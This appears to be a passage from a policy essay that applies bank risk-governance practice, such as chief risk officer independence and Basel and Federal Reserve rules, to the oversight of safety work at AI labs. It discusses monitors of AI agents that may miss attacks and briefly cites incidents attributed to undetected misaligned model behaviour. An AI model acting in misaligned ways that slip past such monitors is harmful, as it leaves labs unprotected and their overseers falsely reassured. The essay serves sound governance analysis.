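The bank clauses protect someone in the second line, whose main task is to check how the first line manages its risks. The Basel Committee also asks the risk function to encourage business managers to examine their risks critically themselves, rather than rely on the function's monitoring.

At a lab, the same people often build a safeguard and judge whether it is good enough. TNW reports that OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and also designed ways to contain them. Altman gave the head of preparedness both tasks too, saying the job was to "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, according to Engadget.

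In December 2023, one OpenAI team was responsible for preventing misuse of existing models, while the Superalignment team developed safety standards for future models more capable than people, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. This division between present and future dangers did not separate the people who built safeguards from those who assessed them.

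In a hypothetical case, a safety team spends eight months building a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The lab will release the model if fewer than 1 in 100 determined attempts get past the filter. The team makes 1,000 attempts, mostly using attacks it designed the filter to stop, and 8 succeed, so the filter passes. A group that did not work on the filter then makes 1,000 attempts, and 30 succeed. The filter now fails, even though the first team reported its results honestly.

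A builder also has reasons to stop looking for weaknesses once the result is good enough. Another weakness would mean more work for the same people and might make their eight months look wasted. In a bank, the bond desk would buy a hedge to reduce its bad-year loss, and the CRO's staff would assess whether it would work. Because the CRO's staff had not chosen the hedge, they could call it useless without criticising themselves.

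Banks do not completely separate designing risk controls from judging them. A CRO designs the system of limits and warnings, and the Federal Reserve makes the CRO responsible for correcting weaknesses in risk management, so the CRO may have to judge his or her own system. Internal auditors address part of this problem, because the Basel Committee bars them from developing, implementing or operating the risk management function they review.

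Labs also have good reasons to let the same people work on the filter and test it. Someone who knows how the filter works can suggest a way to strengthen it in two weeks, while someone who only tests it may only be able to suggest a delay. Few people have either skill, and a small lab may need all of them to work on the filter.

The two tasks can also be hard to separate technically. An AI agent's monitor can be a safeguard, because it may block dangerous actions, and a source of evidence about the risk, because it records how often the agent attempts them. If the monitor misses a kind of attack, the lab is unprotected against it and also concludes that it never happens. Kommersant reports that an OpenAI representative attributed incidents in September partly to a lack of measures for detecting misaligned behaviour, and partly to models developing faster than expected. An independent check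 of the monitor is especially useful in those conditions, but few people are qualified to do it.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic partly separate safety work from its review. At Google DeepMind, staff build safeguards and write the safety case, and a governance function decides whether to accept it. At Anthropic, employees who did not draft a Risk Report look for its weaknesses. Neither company has published who appraises these reviewers, so they may report to the people whose work they review.

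### Whether separation costs knowledge

The labs' best argument for keeping safety staff close to development is that people outside it cannot judge a model well. Researchers may know things about a model that nobody has yet written down, and that knowledge may change every few weeks. If researchers have just taught a model to use new laboratory software, a tester who has not heard about it may test the model without the software and wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. Mark Chen adds that OpenAI now trains and releases models faster, which leaves less time to explain such changes to another department.

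Banks have a version of this problem because traders understand their positions better than risk staff do. Banks try to solve it by giving the risk function information and a place in early discussions while keeping it out of the business's chain of command.

The Federal Reserve's rule for some foreign banks, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the US chief risk officer to work in the bank's American operations and to report directly to both the US risk committee and the global chief risk officer or an equivalent executive. The officer therefore works near the people who take the risks but does not report to them.

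Some banks also give the CRO a seat on the committee that approves loans. In a footnote, the Basel Committee says this lets the CRO learn about possible loans and how staff assess borrowers. Some banks have found it better to give the CRO only a veto there, so that the CRO doesn't share responsibility for the loans. At a lab, a head of safety could attend the meetings where researchers plan a training run and have the power to object, but not be responsible for meeting the schedule.

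Risk staff at a bank have sources of information besides the trading desk. The finance department checks profits and losses and reports them to the board, management and the business. Paul Reynolds of Fifth Third also gave his risk committee economic forecasts and data on how other banks were performing, according to Bank Director. A lab has less to compare itself with, but it could give its assessors the test results and training logs directly, without the research team selecting them.

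Part of the labs' argument still holds after this comparison. The right to see documents does not make researchers speak candidly, and they may be guarded with someone who can stop their project. This is a bigger problem at a lab than at a bank because less of what matters is in the documents. A head of safety who reports only to directors might have every log and still not know which result worried the researchers.

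A risk officer who works close to the people taking the risks may know about a problem and have no safe way to report it, so closeness does not guarantee that a warning reaches the directors. JPMorgan Chase's London investment office had its own risk officer, but by Jamie Dimon's account the bank's risk committee received wrong information in 2012.

OpenAI's outside assessors have independence without broad access. Altman promised "employee level" access, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the four assessing organisations had very narrow access and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that she also said none could see the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors at Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive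 conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

OpenAI answered that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the company says it is giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools. These terms are reasonable for a pilot but would be a poor substitute for an internal risk function. An employee who reported to the directors could read the messages, talk to colleagues and use the test systems every day.

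Dividing the work between two groups would preserve most of the benefit that Chen wants. The people who build safeguards need to work with researchers from the start, and they could report to the head of research. A smaller group that judges the safeguards could sit nearby and report to the chief executive and the directors. Its members could build safeguards between reviews, much as some banks rotate staff between business and risk roles, but they should not review their own work. That separation would be harder to arrange at a lab than at a bank, because a lab may use the same filter in several successive models.

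### What labs could adopt, and what needs a supervisor

A lab's board could adopt eight of the nine clauses without a new law. The exception is notice to a supervisor, since no American authority has the job of receiving it. If a larger company owns the lab, the parent's directors would need to act. Alphabet could adapt the rule for foreign banks by having a head of safety who works at Google DeepMind but reports to a board committee and a risk executive at the parent.

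The most useful rule would require directors to approve any change to the head of safety's post before it takes effect. Another would require someone to tell the board committee whenever the head of safety and the chief executive disagree about a release. Either rule would have changed the Monday-to-Friday case. With both, the directors would have heard about the dispute while they could still have prevented the transfer.

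Sharma proposes similar rules for decisions to pause. A company should specify who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. Sharma also wants the responsible board committee to hear promptly when management bypasses a safeguard, and the company to set the consequences in advance.

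A right to pause is also less useful if the company cannot afford to pause. Sharma suggests that before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer calculate the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as showing $131 billion in cash on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But he estimates its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and a pause would not cancel them. Anthropic has at least warned investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

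Customers could enforce some promises through contracts. Sharma advises companies that buy AI services to ask for notice when promised protections change materially, the right to have the problem corrected, and a way to leave the contract where possible. A large customer could require notice when a lab removes its head of safety. California's attorney general could also enforce rules that a lab puts in its published framework.

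A board can usually repeal any of these measures, which weakens them all. In February 2026, Anthropic's board replaced the company's promise to pause, with public notice and published reasons. It could withdraw a rule on the RSO in the same way, perhaps when the rule became inconvenient.

A supervisor is also needed when the directors support the chief executive. If they approve the head of safety's transfer, he or she has no other body inside the company to turn to. A supervisor could hear both accounts and find out whether a move described as voluntary really was. It could also refuse to approve an unsuitable successor, as British bank regulators can, or set a deadline for filling the vacancy.

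Outside approval also makes exceptions harder to abuse. Under rules reproduced by Better Regulation, Ireland lets a smaller bank give the CRO's duties to someone who already holds another control post, but only with the central bank's prior approval. A lab's directors could decide on their own to let a chief scientist also judge the risks of the models. They might have good reasons, but they would also avoid hiring someone more likely to refuse a launch.

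The EU's AI Office is the closest thing the labs have to such a supervisor. It can ask a lab who monitors systemic risk and demand documents, but no published rule requires a lab to tell it when that person loses the post. If labs had to give prompt notice with reasons, as the EU's guidelines expect of significant banks, the Office could ask about the Friday transfer before the product launched the following week.
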